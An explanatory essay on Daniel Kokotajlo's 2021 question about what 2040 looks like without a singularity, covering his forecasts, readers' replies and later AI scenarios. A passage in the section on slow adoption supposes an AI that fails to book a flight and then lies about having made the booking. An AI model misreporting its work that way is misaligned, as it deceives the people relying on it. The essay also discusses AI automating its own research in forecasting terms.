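# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 question about 2040 without a singularity

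## What did Kokotajlo ask in 2021, and what did he predict for 2040?

In May 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what the world of 2040 will probably look like if no superintelligent AI arrives first. He posted the question on LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers take a strong interest in AI and its dangers. He gave his own tentative answer in a list of 19 entries, ranging from the price of energy to household robots, and asked people to object. About two dozen answers followed.

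According to his own short biography, Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about AI, and then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk. He was working there when he wrote the 2040 list and, three months later, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story of the near future. He worked at OpenAI after that.

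The list measures AI progress against GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. A language model like GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview for the cloud-computing firm Lambda, Li described GPT-3 as the largest language model anyone had trained, with 175 billion parameters and 3.14 × 10²³ operations of training compute. Earlier models mostly needed extra training for each new task. GPT-3 could attempt a task from a prompt, which consisted of a written instruction and a few examples, and people had begun to describe writing prompts as a kind of programming.

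Kokotajlo wanted things that would probably happen by 2040 "even conditional on no super-powerful AGI / intelligence explosion / etc." AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Either event would count as a singularity, after which ordinary trends stop being much of a guide. An answer to his question is therefore a conditional forecast: it concerns what happens if the assumption holds, and leaves open how likely the assumption is. (Kokotajlo himself did not expect it to hold.)

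Kokotajlo wanted a future of the "business as usual, you'd be a fool not to plan for this" sort, and added that "plan for" does not mean "count on". He welcomed contrarian views but was most interested in predictions that experts would find uncontroversial or that came from extending measured trends into the future.

A year earlier, Kokotajlo had made a looser list, *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which included anything plausible that might matter to AI safety or policy. In it he complained that people tend to picture advanced AI arriving in a world like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. The list came with a button that generated random futures from probabilities the reader entered, and Kokotajlo once found the results so crazy that he decided his own probabilities were too high. For 2040, an entry had to be probable,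 not just plausible.

### The list

Kokotajlo's list begins with energy and computing, which most of its AI entries depend on. In his 2040 scenario, energy costs a tenth of what it did in 2021, because solar power keeps getting cheaper, though a little more slowly than before, and better storage evens out the supply. He later said he mainly meant energy for training and running giant neural networks. He was less confident that household energy would become that cheap, but still thought it probable. He also added fusion as a likely contributor, though he was unsure whether it could compete with solar. Several people who replied thought a tenfold drop was too large.

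In Kokotajlo's 2040 scenario, computing for neural networks is 100 times cheaper, and someone has trained models with 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. He thought these models would be about the size of a human brain, with a somewhat better architecture than GPT-3 but nothing radically new. He guessed that they would improve on GPT-3 about as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-1, the first model in the series.

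The brain comparison is consistent with the rest. According to Li, the brain has over 100 trillion synapses, about three orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 has parameters, and in another entry the biggest models of 2040 are three orders of magnitude bigger than GPT-3. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, use the rule that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word-fragments) the model reads in training. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, which agrees with Li's figure. By the same rule, if parameters grow 1,000-fold and compute grows 100,000-fold, training text can grow 100-fold.

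Kokotajlo predicts that running the biggest models will cost only a bit more in 2040 than running GPT-3 did in 2021. This is harder to reconcile with his other figures, because a model 1,000 times larger needs roughly 1,000 times the arithmetic for each word, and hardware that is 100 times cheaper would still leave it about ten times as expensive to run. The remaining factor of ten might come from the specialised chips he mentions in connection with smaller models. He expects models the size of GPT-3 to be cheap enough to give away, and better than the original because of longer training, cleaner data, fine-tuning (further training on the task at hand) and decades of practice with prompts.

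In Kokotajlo's predicted 2040, every application that enthusiasts were proposing for GPT-3 in 2021 exists and works as well as they hoped, though it took two decades and bigger models. A billion people talk every day to chatbots that are in most ways more engaging than the average human. Other chatbots handle jobs such as customer support, and predictive tools use a person's writing to estimate whether they will buy a product or vote Republican. Video games use neural networks for characters, opponents and photorealistic graphics. Most people own one or two virtual reality headsets, and many use them for work.

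Kokotajlo's entries outside computing are more mixed. He predicted that all cars would be battery-electric, with the range of a 2020s petrol car and much lower running costs. He also predicted that they would drive themselves, helped by cheap laser sensors, many hand-coded safety rules and regulations that let them start in restricted areas. But he said he was not so sure about this, and part of him wondered whether self-driving cars would fail to happen on business as usual. He included drone delivery mainly to ask why it had not happened already. He later added that a man who worked on Amazon's drones had told him that 95% of the job was working out how to meet safety regulations, and that neural networks made this harder because nobody could prove anything about their safety.

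In Kokotajlo's 2040, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is fast, cheap and global. SpaceX's Starship rocket, or something similar, carries cargo to low Earth orbit for perhaps $50 a kilogram, down from about $1,000 in 2021 and $5,000 five years earlier. As a result, Elon Musk probably gets a Mars colony and NASA a Moon base. Most cities have a factory that 3D-prints metal and plastic goods within hours. A robot that can load a dishwasher, climb stairs and open doors sells for less than $50,000, maybe as little as $7,500, compared with $74,500 for the four-legged Spot Mini in 2021, but Kokotajlo thought such robots might remain toys for rich people. World GDP is a bit less than twice its 2021 level, and poverty has fallen but not disappeared. He set aside two of Musk's other companies, the tunnelling firm Boring Company and the brain-implant firm Neuralink, though he suspected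 that at least one would be very important.

### Where the figures came from

When a reader asked how he had made the list, Kokotajlo replied that he had written it from memory one night when he was having trouble concentrating on his actual work. The entries were things he had already concluded were probable, some by extrapolating trends. He did not consider himself an expert and would not have been surprised to be wrong about several of them.

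His respect for trends came from AI Impacts, particularly its project on sudden leaps in technology. AI Impacts (2020) lists him as one of the project's four primary authors. He was surprised by how many supposed leaps had fairly steady trends on either side. He also tested the idea by predicting that the power-to-weight ratio of engines would follow a neat trend over two hundred years, and found that it did. So his first step with any future technology was to look for an existing trend to extend.

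The project's results partly support him. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) measures a leap by how many years early it came. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a leap of 95 years. Of 38 trends, 20 contained at least one leap of ten years or more, and ten events produced leaps of over a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The researchers had deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps, but even among these, a clear century-sized leap occurred only about 0.001 times per trend per year, or roughly a 2% chance over 19 years. The project counted only progress that ran ahead of the trend, not trends that stalled, so it gives a forecaster good reason not to expect sudden jumps but less reason to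 trust that solar panels will keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

Kokotajlo seems to have allowed for something like this. As he remembered it, continuing the solar trend made energy about 25 times cheaper by 2040, and he lowered this to 10 times to be a bit conservative. His other price forecasts are similarly cautious when converted into yearly rates, whether or not he intended it.

| | Price in 2040 on the list | Implied fall per year | Fall per year on the trend |
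|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10 times lower | 11% | 16% (his solar extrapolation) |
| Computing for neural networks | 100 times lower | 22% | 28% (the chip trend that Cottier and colleagues use) |
| Cargo to low orbit | 20 times lower | 15% | 28% (his own figures for the five years to 2021) |

These gaps compound over 19 years. If launch prices had kept falling by 28% a year, sending a kilogram to orbit in 2040 would cost about $2 instead of $50.

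### Do the compute and GDP figures add up?

In the comments, Kokotajlo defended the increase of five orders of magnitude in training compute. Two would come from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending, since he found it hard to imagine that nobody would spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2040. Spending would therefore have to rise 1,000-fold from GPT-3's cost to reach a billion dollars, which implies that GPT-3 cost $1 million.

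Published estimates of GPT-3's training cost are higher. Li estimated that training it would take 355 years on a single Nvidia V100 chip, which comes to $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour. A billion dollars is 217 times that, or 2.3 orders of magnitude more, which brings the total to only 4.3 orders of magnitude. That is about 22,000 times GPT-3's compute, compared with 100,000 times in the list. Cottier and colleagues use a different method and get about $4 million. They count only the value the chips lose while in use, but they include all of development, with its failed runs and experiments. Their median guess is that development takes 2.2 times the compute of the final run. Dividing $4 million by 2.2 gives about $1.8 million for GPT-3's final run, which brings the total to 4.7 orders of magnitude.

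Kokotajlo's figures, as he gave them, fall short of five orders of magnitude by a factor of two to five. That is a small error for a forecast in powers of ten, and reasonable changes to his inputs could close the gap. He thought somebody would surely spend a billion dollars, but he didn't mean that as a ceiling, and at Li's price $4.6 billion would be enough. His two orders of magnitude from hardware also look low. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.7 over 19 years. Adding the 2.3 from Li's price gives almost exactly five. The growth rate is uncertain (the 90% range is 0.10 to 0.18, or 1.9 to 3.4 orders of magnitude by 2040), and it describes past growth, which may not continue.

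Energy could make the hardware figure too optimistic, which is presumably why Kokotajlo named it as the limiting factor. In 2020 Kokotajlo had the impression that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the cost of computing, so cheaper energy alone would not help much. Cottier and colleagues find that energy averages 9% of the combined hardware and energy cost of training. If chips became 100 times cheaper but drew as much power per operation as before, hardware would fall from 91% to 0.91% of the original total, energy would stay at 9%, and the total would fall only about tenfold. If electricity also became ten times cheaper, the total would fall about 55-fold. This example is pessimistic because chips do become more efficient, but it shows why Kokotajlo's list, which is mostly about AI, begins with solar panels.

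If Kokotajlo's GDP forecast of "a bit less than twice" means 1.9 times, the yearly growth rate g over 19 years satisfies (1 + g)¹⁹ = 1.9, which makes g about 3.4%. That is ordinary growth for the world economy and doubles output roughly every 20 years. Kokotajlo had noted in 2020 that the economy's doubling time shrank for millennia and seems to have stopped shrinking around 1960. His forecast for 2040 continues the pattern since 1960, even though it also includes energy at a tenth of the price and brain-sized language models, neither of which he expected to change growth dramatically.

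### The military entry

One entry is hard to understand without the post it links to, Kokotajlo's 2020 *What a 20-year-lead in military tech might look like*. The post describes technologies he thought likely to matter in a conventional war around 2040. He said he had no official expertise, and guessed that he would replace a third of them if he became an expert.

Kokotajlo considered command and control more important than everything else combined. Long-range guided weapons can already hit nearly anything whose position is known, so the advantage goes to whichever side finds the other first. That favours satellites, spy drones, robust networks and AI that can process more data than human analysts have time to read.

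Kokotajlo next predicts automatically aimed guns. In the simple version, a camera and computer mounted on an infantry rifle pull the trigger when the bullet would hit. A more advanced version also steers the barrel. Soldiers fire most bullets in war to keep the enemy's heads down, and they have to expose themselves to do it. With a self-aiming rifle, a soldier could stay behind a wall and hold the gun around the corner. Infantry with these rifles could pin down a larger force almost at once, with far less ammunition.

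Drone swarms are the third main item, and the argument for them is mostly about price. Kokotajlo put the cost of a small drone carrying a grenade-sized charge at $10,000, which he considered conservative. At that price, 1,000 drones cost about as much as a tank, and 200 about as much as a cruise missile. Even an automatic turret might shoot down only ten or so before the rest arrived. He expected pickup trucks full of drones to displace tanks, as aircraft carriers displaced battleships.

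Kokotajlo wrote the 2020 post to show how large an advantage a group would gain if its AI could do 20 years of ordinary engineering in much less time, even if the AI invented nothing that human engineers could not. In the 2040 list, the same 20 years pass at the normal human pace. The new weapons exist by 2040, but no major war has happened, so most large armed forces still consist of tanks, aircraft carriers and the like. The new weapons have been tested in proxy wars and civil wars, and it is increasingly apparent that the old ones are obsolete.

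## What did the answers add, dispute and imagine?

Most of the 24 answers are lists or arguments, and only a few tell a story. The thread has 87 comments, according to LessWrong's *Futurism* index page. Readers argued at length over two of Kokotajlo's entries, energy and drone delivery, and added subjects he had left out. He had written about technology because he happened to have thought about it, but he had also asked for geopolitical and cultural predictions.

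### Energy

A reader called Jacopo thought a tenfold fall in energy prices was too large and guessed two- or threefold. Jacopo argued that shortages of metal and land did not yet hold back solar and wind power, but would by the time those sources supplied most of the world's energy. Land would be especially scarce in crowded places such as India, China, Europe and Japan. People also use more energy when it gets cheaper, especially in poor countries, which pushes the price partway back up. Another reader added that if demand responds strongly enough to price, people will keep using more until producers hit a new shortage. This reader doubted that AI would affect energy prices as much as air conditioning in South America and Africa would.

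One reply was that people had long predicted metal shortages and had usually been wrong. In the standard example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon in 1980 that five metals would become more expensive within ten years, and Ehrlich lost. Jacopo accepted the history but kept a weaker version of the argument. As solar panels become cheaper to manufacture, raw materials make up more of their cost, so even if metal prices hold steady, panels eventually stop getting cheaper. A tenfold price drop might also require five times as much energy, which Jacopo thought meant 100 times as much wind and solar power within 20 years. The two figures are consistent if wind and solar start at about 5% of the world's energy and end up supplying nearly all of it. Simon's bet is weak evidence about growth on that scale.

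In reply, Kokotajlo narrowed his claim to power for AI. He thought builders could keep adding solar panels on empty, sunny land more or less indefinitely, and that demand from AI might bring the price down. Someone asked whether cooling would make sunny places bad sites for data centres. Kokotajlo guessed, without calculating it, that cheap power would outweigh the cost of extra cooling. Another reader suggested training models only in summer, or putting data centres in orbit, where the sun always shines, if launch prices fell to $10 a kilogram.

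The cost of the grid is a more serious problem for Kokotajlo's original claim. A reader pointed out that transmission (the long-distance lines) makes up 13% of the cost of electricity, and distribution (the local network) another 31%. Electricity Forum's *U.S. Electricity and natural gas prices explained* has the same split, with generation making up the other 56%. Cheaper solar panels reduce only the cost of generation. Even if generation were free, customers would still pay 44% of the old price, so electricity would be about 2.3 times cheaper instead of 10 times. To get to 10, delivery would also have to become more than four times cheaper.

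Delivering electricity has been getting more expensive in the United States. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, major utilities cut their spending on power production from 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.6 cents in 2020, after inflation, while their spending on delivery rose from 2.6 cents to 4.3. The total fell by only 5%, from 9.4 cents to 8.9, even though production spending fell by about a third.

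Kokotajlo called the grid objection a good point. His narrower claim is better supported, because large industrial customers receive power at high voltage and pay close to the wholesale price. In 2025 they paid an average of 8.62 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States, compared with 17.30 cents for households, according to the EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. A data centre beside its own solar farm could avoid most of the grid, but its owner would have to pay for storage or shut it down at night.

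### What the list left out

The list contained almost nothing about population. One answer, apparently by johnswentworth, a reader who studied the history of progress for a living, predicted that worldwide fertility would be below the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman by 2040. The population would still be growing because people would be living longer, but fewer workers would be supporting more old people. Taxes in rich countries would probably rise, since pensions and healthcare already dominate their budgets and older voters would block any cuts. Much higher immigration could help, but he did not think it was the most likely outcome.

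These predictions come closer to what Kokotajlo asked for than many of his own. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2040 was in their mid-forties or older in 2021, so a forecaster can more or less count them. Johnswentworth's forecast for China is less certain. He expected Chinese income per head to reach the level of today's rich countries, after which growth would slow and the Communist Party, whose popularity depends on growth, would probably face some political instability. He mentioned the European Union's $36,000 per head in 2019 as a benchmark. China was then at about $10,000, so reaching that level would take growth of roughly 6% a year for two decades.

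He also predicted that by 2040 scientists would basically understand the main causes of most age-related diseases and would have treatments that worked in the laboratory. He expected readers to find this prediction wild. His forecasts of more dependants and higher taxes assume that such treatments would not yet be in wide use.

A reader called rayom asked why the list had no biotechnology. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't thought much about it and knew little about it, which was why he had posted a question. Jacopo put the chance of a malaria vaccine by 2040 at about 80%. Another reader then pointed out that a candidate had reached 77% effectiveness in a mid-stage trial the month before. Jacopo had known only about the earlier trial and said the estimate should go way up. Someone else predicted that rich countries would press parents to accept gene therapy for newborns about as strongly as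 they encourage vaccination, on the grounds that everyone who pays for healthcare shares the cost of preventable diseases.

The longest list had 30 entries. Its author predicted that more than 10% of the meat sold in the West would be lab-grown, that 65% of people would live in cities, and that a holiday on a space station would cost less than $20,000. Kokotajlo liked the list but doubted ten of its entries:

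- producing hydrogen and methane with cheap summer power
- hydrogen-powered planes
- hydrogen overtaking gas for home heating
- launch prices below $10 a kilogram
- hairdressers who work in moving cars
- delivery at a tenth of the cost
- body cameras on all Western police
- cancer vaccines as part of regular treatment
- laws in several countries against satellite surveillance
- brain implants on sale to healthy people

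The most substantial answer came from a reader who defended hydrogen. The reader said Germany already had more than a week's worth of hours a year when the wholesale market paid people to use electricity, and that more solar power would add more. Batteries can move energy from noon to midnight, but they are too expensive for moving it from July to January, so a country that runs on sun and wind would need to turn its summer surplus into fuel. This also complicates Kokotajlo's first entry, since energy could be ten times cheaper in summer but nowhere near that in winter. Kokotajlo also doubted a figure for launch prices that was more cautious than his own trend would give.

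Sam Clarke spent 20 minutes listing predictions before reading anyone else's. In Clarke's 2040, language models search and summarise cases for lawyers and suggest inferences, but humans still make the decisions. AI runs almost all warehouses, filters most of what people see on social media and makes lending decisions for banks. Education and international travel have hardly changed, and more than 80% of people have psychotherapy or something like it. Clarke also expected somewhat less discrimination against marginalised groups, because gay people, feminists and vegans had all gained acceptance in previous decades. Another reader objected that those groups shared one set of values, and that people outside it could find it harder to be open about themselves as society became more polarised.

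A few readers expected very little change. One was amazed at how little had improved in the previous twenty years. In that reader's view, the internet had been the only real change, in the 1990s, and AI would be the next, whenever it came. Another agreed and thought future historians might remember the period as a blank.

### War

Kokotajlo's list assumed no major war. One reader answered, mostly as a joke, that China and the United States would fight an all-out war over Taiwan and cripple the world, so AI alignment (getting AI to do what people want) would no longer be an issue. When Kokotajlo asked for the reasoning, the reader gave probabilities. The table compares them with McGuire and Ottinger's later estimate, in *Formosa*, for an invasion within ten years.

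| | The 2021 answer | McGuire and Ottinger |
|---|---|---|
| China occupies or invades Taiwan | 90% | 37% |
| The United States defends it | 30% | 50% |
| The war becomes nuclear | 30% | 5% |
| All three | 8.1% | 0.9% |

The 8.1% is a rough upper bound on what the reader believed. The 30% for nuclear war applied only to a drawn-out conflict, and the reader thought China might win quickly. (If China invaded soon, the reader would have put American intervention at perhaps 50%, which raises the product to 13.5%.)

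Kokotajlo challenged the 90% estimate. He asked whether the Chinese government achieved 90% of its medium-term goals, and whether the reader was always right about what those goals were. A third reader thought these were the wrong questions. Competent governments choose goals they expect to reach, so a good record is weak evidence about any particular goal, and taking Taiwan may be harder than the average one. This reader thought China could certainly take the island if nobody intervened, so the outcome depended on whether the United States would. That seems right, and it makes 90% hard to defend without a separate argument about American policy.

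Most of the ninefold gap between the two totals comes from the nuclear step, where the estimates differ by a factor of six. McGuire's 5% is a guess based on nuclear powers' record of keeping their wars conventional, even when losing. Most of the remaining risk is accidental. For example, an American strike on anti-ship missiles might also destroy nuclear ones, and each side might then misread the other's next move. The 2021 reader gave no argument for the 30% estimate.

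Mary Chernyshenko predicted that there would still be wars in Europe and that they would move west of Ukraine, if Ukraine still existed. Another reader objected that this would mean either open war between Russia and NATO or the collapse of both NATO and the EU. Chernyshenko had in mind a series of ethnic conflicts that would spring up quietly, but then conceded that this was probably "just depression speaking". Others suggested that Serbia, or Greece and Turkey, could fight without causing NATO to collapse.

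Two answers dealt with nuclear weapons. Sammy Martin thought Kokotajlo's account of military technology had missed the spread of these weapons to more countries and the development of smaller ones, including warheads for drones and cruise missiles. Another reader expected small terrorist groups to obtain portable nuclear bombs and destroy much of at least a few major cities. This reader argued that the designs were freely available and that the hard part was getting enough uranium or plutonium. Kokotajlo's list doesn't include such a disaster, although one could happen without advanced AI.

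### Drone delivery

Kokotajlo suspected that American aviation regulators were holding up drone delivery. One reader replied that if so, China should already have it, and proposed noise as the real obstacle. A drone stays up by pushing air downwards, which is loud, and a drone big enough for a large parcel would be deafening. Aeroplanes are loud too, but they fly high above houses, while a delivery drone has to come to the door.

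Kokotajlo answered that some cities are noisy anyway and that in the countryside there may be no neighbours to annoy. Another reader pointed out that people put up with lawnmowers, which run for much longer than a drone takes to drop a parcel. Someone reported that at least one Chinese firm was already delivering by drone. This is some evidence for Kokotajlo's explanation, though a single firm could be operating only where noise doesn't matter. About a year and a half later, Kokotajlo wrote that he had since learned the bottleneck was indeed regulation. Regulators can restrict drones because of noise, so the explanations are compatible.

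One reader questioned whether drones solved any problem, given that ordinary delivery worked well. The best answer was that drones would be cheaper because they need no driver. But self-driving vans and pavement robots need no driver either, and they don't use energy to stay in the air.

### Stories

The longest story in the thread describes life with several of Kokotajlo's entries. In it, programmers who remember the old days constantly complain that programs used to crash for a reason. Debugging is now a nightmare, and finding a prompt that works is still largely a matter of brute force. An AI product works beautifully one moment and produces nonsense the next, which people in the trade call "the treacherous swan dive".

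Companies hide these failures by saving good outputs to reuse for similar requests, and by paying people to work out what the AI would have produced if it had worked. People secretly do about 20% of the "AI" work. The rest of the time, the AI does things people once considered miraculous, and customers get used to them and expect more.

More people write books with encouragement from AI, and editors are astonished at how much the quality varies within one manuscript. Rival AI models write endings for the same story, and fans argue over which is truer to it. They also argue over whether, and to what extent, an author is human, and whether a human could have solved an AI-written murder mystery. 3D printing makes fashion change so quickly that some popular people stop following it and wear a few good clothes.

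Another reader predicted that Amazon would sell AI-written books and people would buy them, that other services would write books to order, and that at least one group would make substantial money from erotica. The market for popular fiction by humans would shrink radically. These predictions are much easier to check than the story. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, finds that those with substantial AI text sell on a commercial scale, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy mentions one writer whose 200 chatbot-written romances reportedly sold about 50,000 copies.

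But turning Kokotajlo's entry on successful apps into a story requires deciding what happens when an app fails and who fixes it, a problem that is easy to miss in a list. In the long story, customers would think Kokotajlo had been right, while hidden workers did a fifth of the job. The first aim of AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) is to check in this way whether an abstract view of the future has a plausible concrete version. The month after he posted his question, Kokotajlo helped to organise AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop*, where people wrote and criticised such stories.

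Stories have their own weaknesses. The 20% is given without a calculation, and a story with many details is less likely to come true than any one of those details. Kokotajlo also complained that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. His question more or less forced people to do that, because their stories had to end in 2040 without a singularity. AI that never becomes reliable is a convenient way to produce that ending.

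## Can AI be forecast on the assumption that it never takes off?

One reader thought AI's failure to become reliable was also the most likely reason for a 2040 without a singularity. In that case, the reader argued, current methods would probably have solved the problems people were already working on but failed to generalise to most others, especially those without a giant data set or a controllable environment. Earlier AI booms ended in much the same way. Researchers solved a new class of problems, the class turned out to be limited, and funding and interest declined in an AI winter. The reader found it odd that Kokotajlo's AI entries didn't include such a winter.

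The reader's own prediction for 2040 is much duller. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks like GPT-3, produces graphics for games and perhaps some films, along with translations, summaries and cheap writing for people who aren't reading closely. It mostly handles single steps of a job. Prompt programming is a dead end outside a few narrow uses. Self-driving cars still seem close to arriving, and companies regularly show impressive demonstrations, but nobody can handle the long tail of rare situations a car eventually meets. Chatbots have improved but do roughly the same jobs as in 2021. People can usually tell when they are talking to one and consider it a poor substitute for a human. Companies have stopped spending heavily on big models, so AI doesn't use a dramatic amount of energy.

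Kokotajlo replied that he had tried hard to include only the AI progress that seemed "locked in". He conceded that an AI winter might prevent anyone from spending a billion dollars on a training run, but said that this would break a trend. He then asked whether the reader would conclude that AGI was near if self-driving cars or billion-dollar models existed in 2025.

The reader answered "yes, definitely" for cars but "mostly no" for models, because spending shows how close people believe AGI to be. By the time somebody spends a billion dollars, the reader would already have seen whatever persuaded the spender, which might not be good evidence.

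Kokotajlo's entry on spending is more likely to come true than this exchange suggests. One sufficiently large training run at any time before 2040 would fulfill it, even if the results were disappointing and an AI winter followed. The entry on self-driving cars, by contrast, requires them to be working in 2040. Kokotajlo found the reader's picture "pretty plausible" and said he had trouble reasoning about the subject because "I'm conditionalizing on something I don't expect to happen".

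### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the condition matters so much. Suppose there is a 70% chance that deep learning generalises broadly. If it does, a singularity will probably come before 2040; otherwise, one is unlikely.

| | Deep learning generalises | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at the start | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of no singularity by 2040 in this case | 20% | 90% |
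| Chance of this case and no singularity | 14% | 27% |
| Chance of this case, given no singularity | 34% | 66% |
| Chance of self-driving cars in this case | 95% | 40% |

The chance of no singularity is 14% + 27%, or 41%. Deep learning generalises in 14 of those 41 percentage points, so learning that there was no singularity cuts the chance that it generalises from 70% to about 34%. Before learning this, a forecaster would put the chance of self-driving cars at 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40%, or about 79%. Afterwards, the weights are 0.34 and 0.66, and the chance falls to about 59%.

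The forecast falls by 20 points without any news about cars. Someone who extended the self-driving trend would miss this drop, because the trend comes from a world where the singularity is still possible.

If deep learning generalises and there is still no singularity, something must have stopped the singularity, and the same thing may have stopped the cars. The calculation leaves this out, because it assumes that once we know whether deep learning generalises, the absence of a singularity doesn't change the chance of cars. If the chance of cars were 70% instead of 95% when deep learning generalises without a singularity, the final figure would be 50%.

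The reader's answer about cars in 2025 follows from the same reasoning in reverse. With the original numbers, seeing self-driving cars on the road raises the chance that deep learning generalises from 70% to 85%, and the chance of a singularity by 2040 from 59% to 69%. But if self-driving depends mostly on cheap sensors and hand-written safety rules, the cars should be about equally likely whether or not deep learning generalises, so seeing them would hardly change the forecast. Kokotajlo noticed that this was the source of their disagreement, since the reader thought self-driving cars were more closely connected to AGI than he did.

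### A story that needed a reason

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, ran into a related problem in *The next decades might be wild*, a 2022 story modelled on Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*. Hobbhahn wanted to know what life would feel like if the median date for transformative AI was around 2036. He didn't assume that there would be no singularity by 2040.

In Hobbhahn's scenario for the 2020s, AI systems write more and more of the code for other AI systems, choose their training data and supervise their training. Coding tools more than double a programmer's output, and anyone can generate a realistic 30-minute video from text. Trucks drive themselves on highways but can't manage the first and last miles. In the 2030s, AI becomes able to plan strategically and automates most AI research, but superintelligence is still 10 to 20 years away.

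A commenter, evidently Kokotajlo since he described *What 2026 looks like* as his own, asked why Hobbhahn's story had no singularity, and why research hadn't sped up if AI was doing so much of it. He also thought the story's account of the 2020s was roughly what would happen if progress towards AGI stopped that day and people could only make small adjustments to existing models.

Hobbhahn later decided that his timelines were too long. In April 2023 he wrote that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030, and he came to expect almost everything in about half the time. He still found the underlying trends plausible. He dealt with the missing singularity by moving everything forward, which is reasonable for his story, but someone answering Kokotajlo's 2021 question can't do that and has to explain what held AI back.

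### What might have held AI back

If AI hits a technical wall, the effect depends a lot on when. The AI-winter reader imagined a wall not far beyond GPT-3. A wall in 2026 would leave a very different world, because people would still have decades to find uses for much better models. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report his view that even AI frozen at its current abilities would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. He also thinks predictions of a wall have a terrible record, since every barrier people named was overcome within a couple of years. The best remaining candidate for a barrier is that models need far more data than humans do to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo thinks this matters less for AI research, where more data is easy to generate.

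A great war could stop AI even if the methods worked, as in the thread's joke about a war over Taiwan making AI alignment irrelevant. A war bad enough to halt AI development would rule out a singularity, so learning that there was no singularity makes it more likely that such a war happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of such a war by 2040 is 5%, and that without one the chance of no singularity is 41%, as in the earlier example. Given no singularity, the chance of the war rises to about 11%. Kokotajlo's assumption that there would be no major war is therefore less likely to hold under his own condition that there is no singularity. Such a war would probably also rule out the growing economy and the Mars colony.

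Slow adoption would be much less dramatic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates new methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them, and both from early use and the longer process of adaptation. He sees a big gap between models and products, and points out that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

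Narayanan and Kapoor also expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay they wrote with Kokotajlo and others. (*AI 2027* was a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.) They think nobody can build AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans just by making models bigger in a laboratory, because such AI has to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. Both camps thought it possible that AI would still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. It might do well on average but occasionally fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting lost on the website and then lying about having made the booking. The AI-winter reader expected the same long tail of rare failures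 to hold back self-driving cars.

Kokotajlo's list for 2040 fits slow adoption better than it fits the other explanations. In it, models are enormous and chatbots are popular, but the hoped-for GPT-3 apps take two decades to arrive and the world economy grows at its usual pace.

Kokotajlo doesn't find the explanation convincing. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, predict that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and that the resulting models will overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't be enough to prevent a singularity, because AI companies would be using AI in their own research. Something would also have to slow that research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the need for real-world data and other outside bottlenecks will do this, but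 they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve this kind of self-improvement. They also agree that their view would have failed if strong AGI were in use within a decade.

### Stopping on purpose

Governments could also hold AI back deliberately. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed story about this. Its full title adds "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

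The two countries agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and each regulates its own companies and checks that the other is doing the same. AI companies have to publish their algorithms and show how they train their models, which removes much of the reason to race for secret improvements. Rodriguez and Cox say checking is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. If the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began are to be destroyed, so neither side can use the extra computing power to race even faster than before.

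AI keeps improving under the deal until around 2035, when it matches top human experts at almost every task. The countries then pause AI development almost completely and use these systems to help work out how to make more powerful ones safe. The economy keeps growing during the pause. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* puts American economic growth at a bit over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, so output doubles about every 14 months. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a "citizen's dividend" gives everyone an income.

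Growth is far faster in Plan A than on Kokotajlo's 2021 list. The average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s alone in Plan A, while world output on the list a bit less than doubles in 19 years. The list's household robot sells for less than $50,000 and might be only a toy for the rich, whereas robots in Plan A are so useful that governments have to limit their numbers, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. The reviewer thought growth of 30% to 60% a year was more likely, but even 30% would multiply output more than sixfold in seven years.

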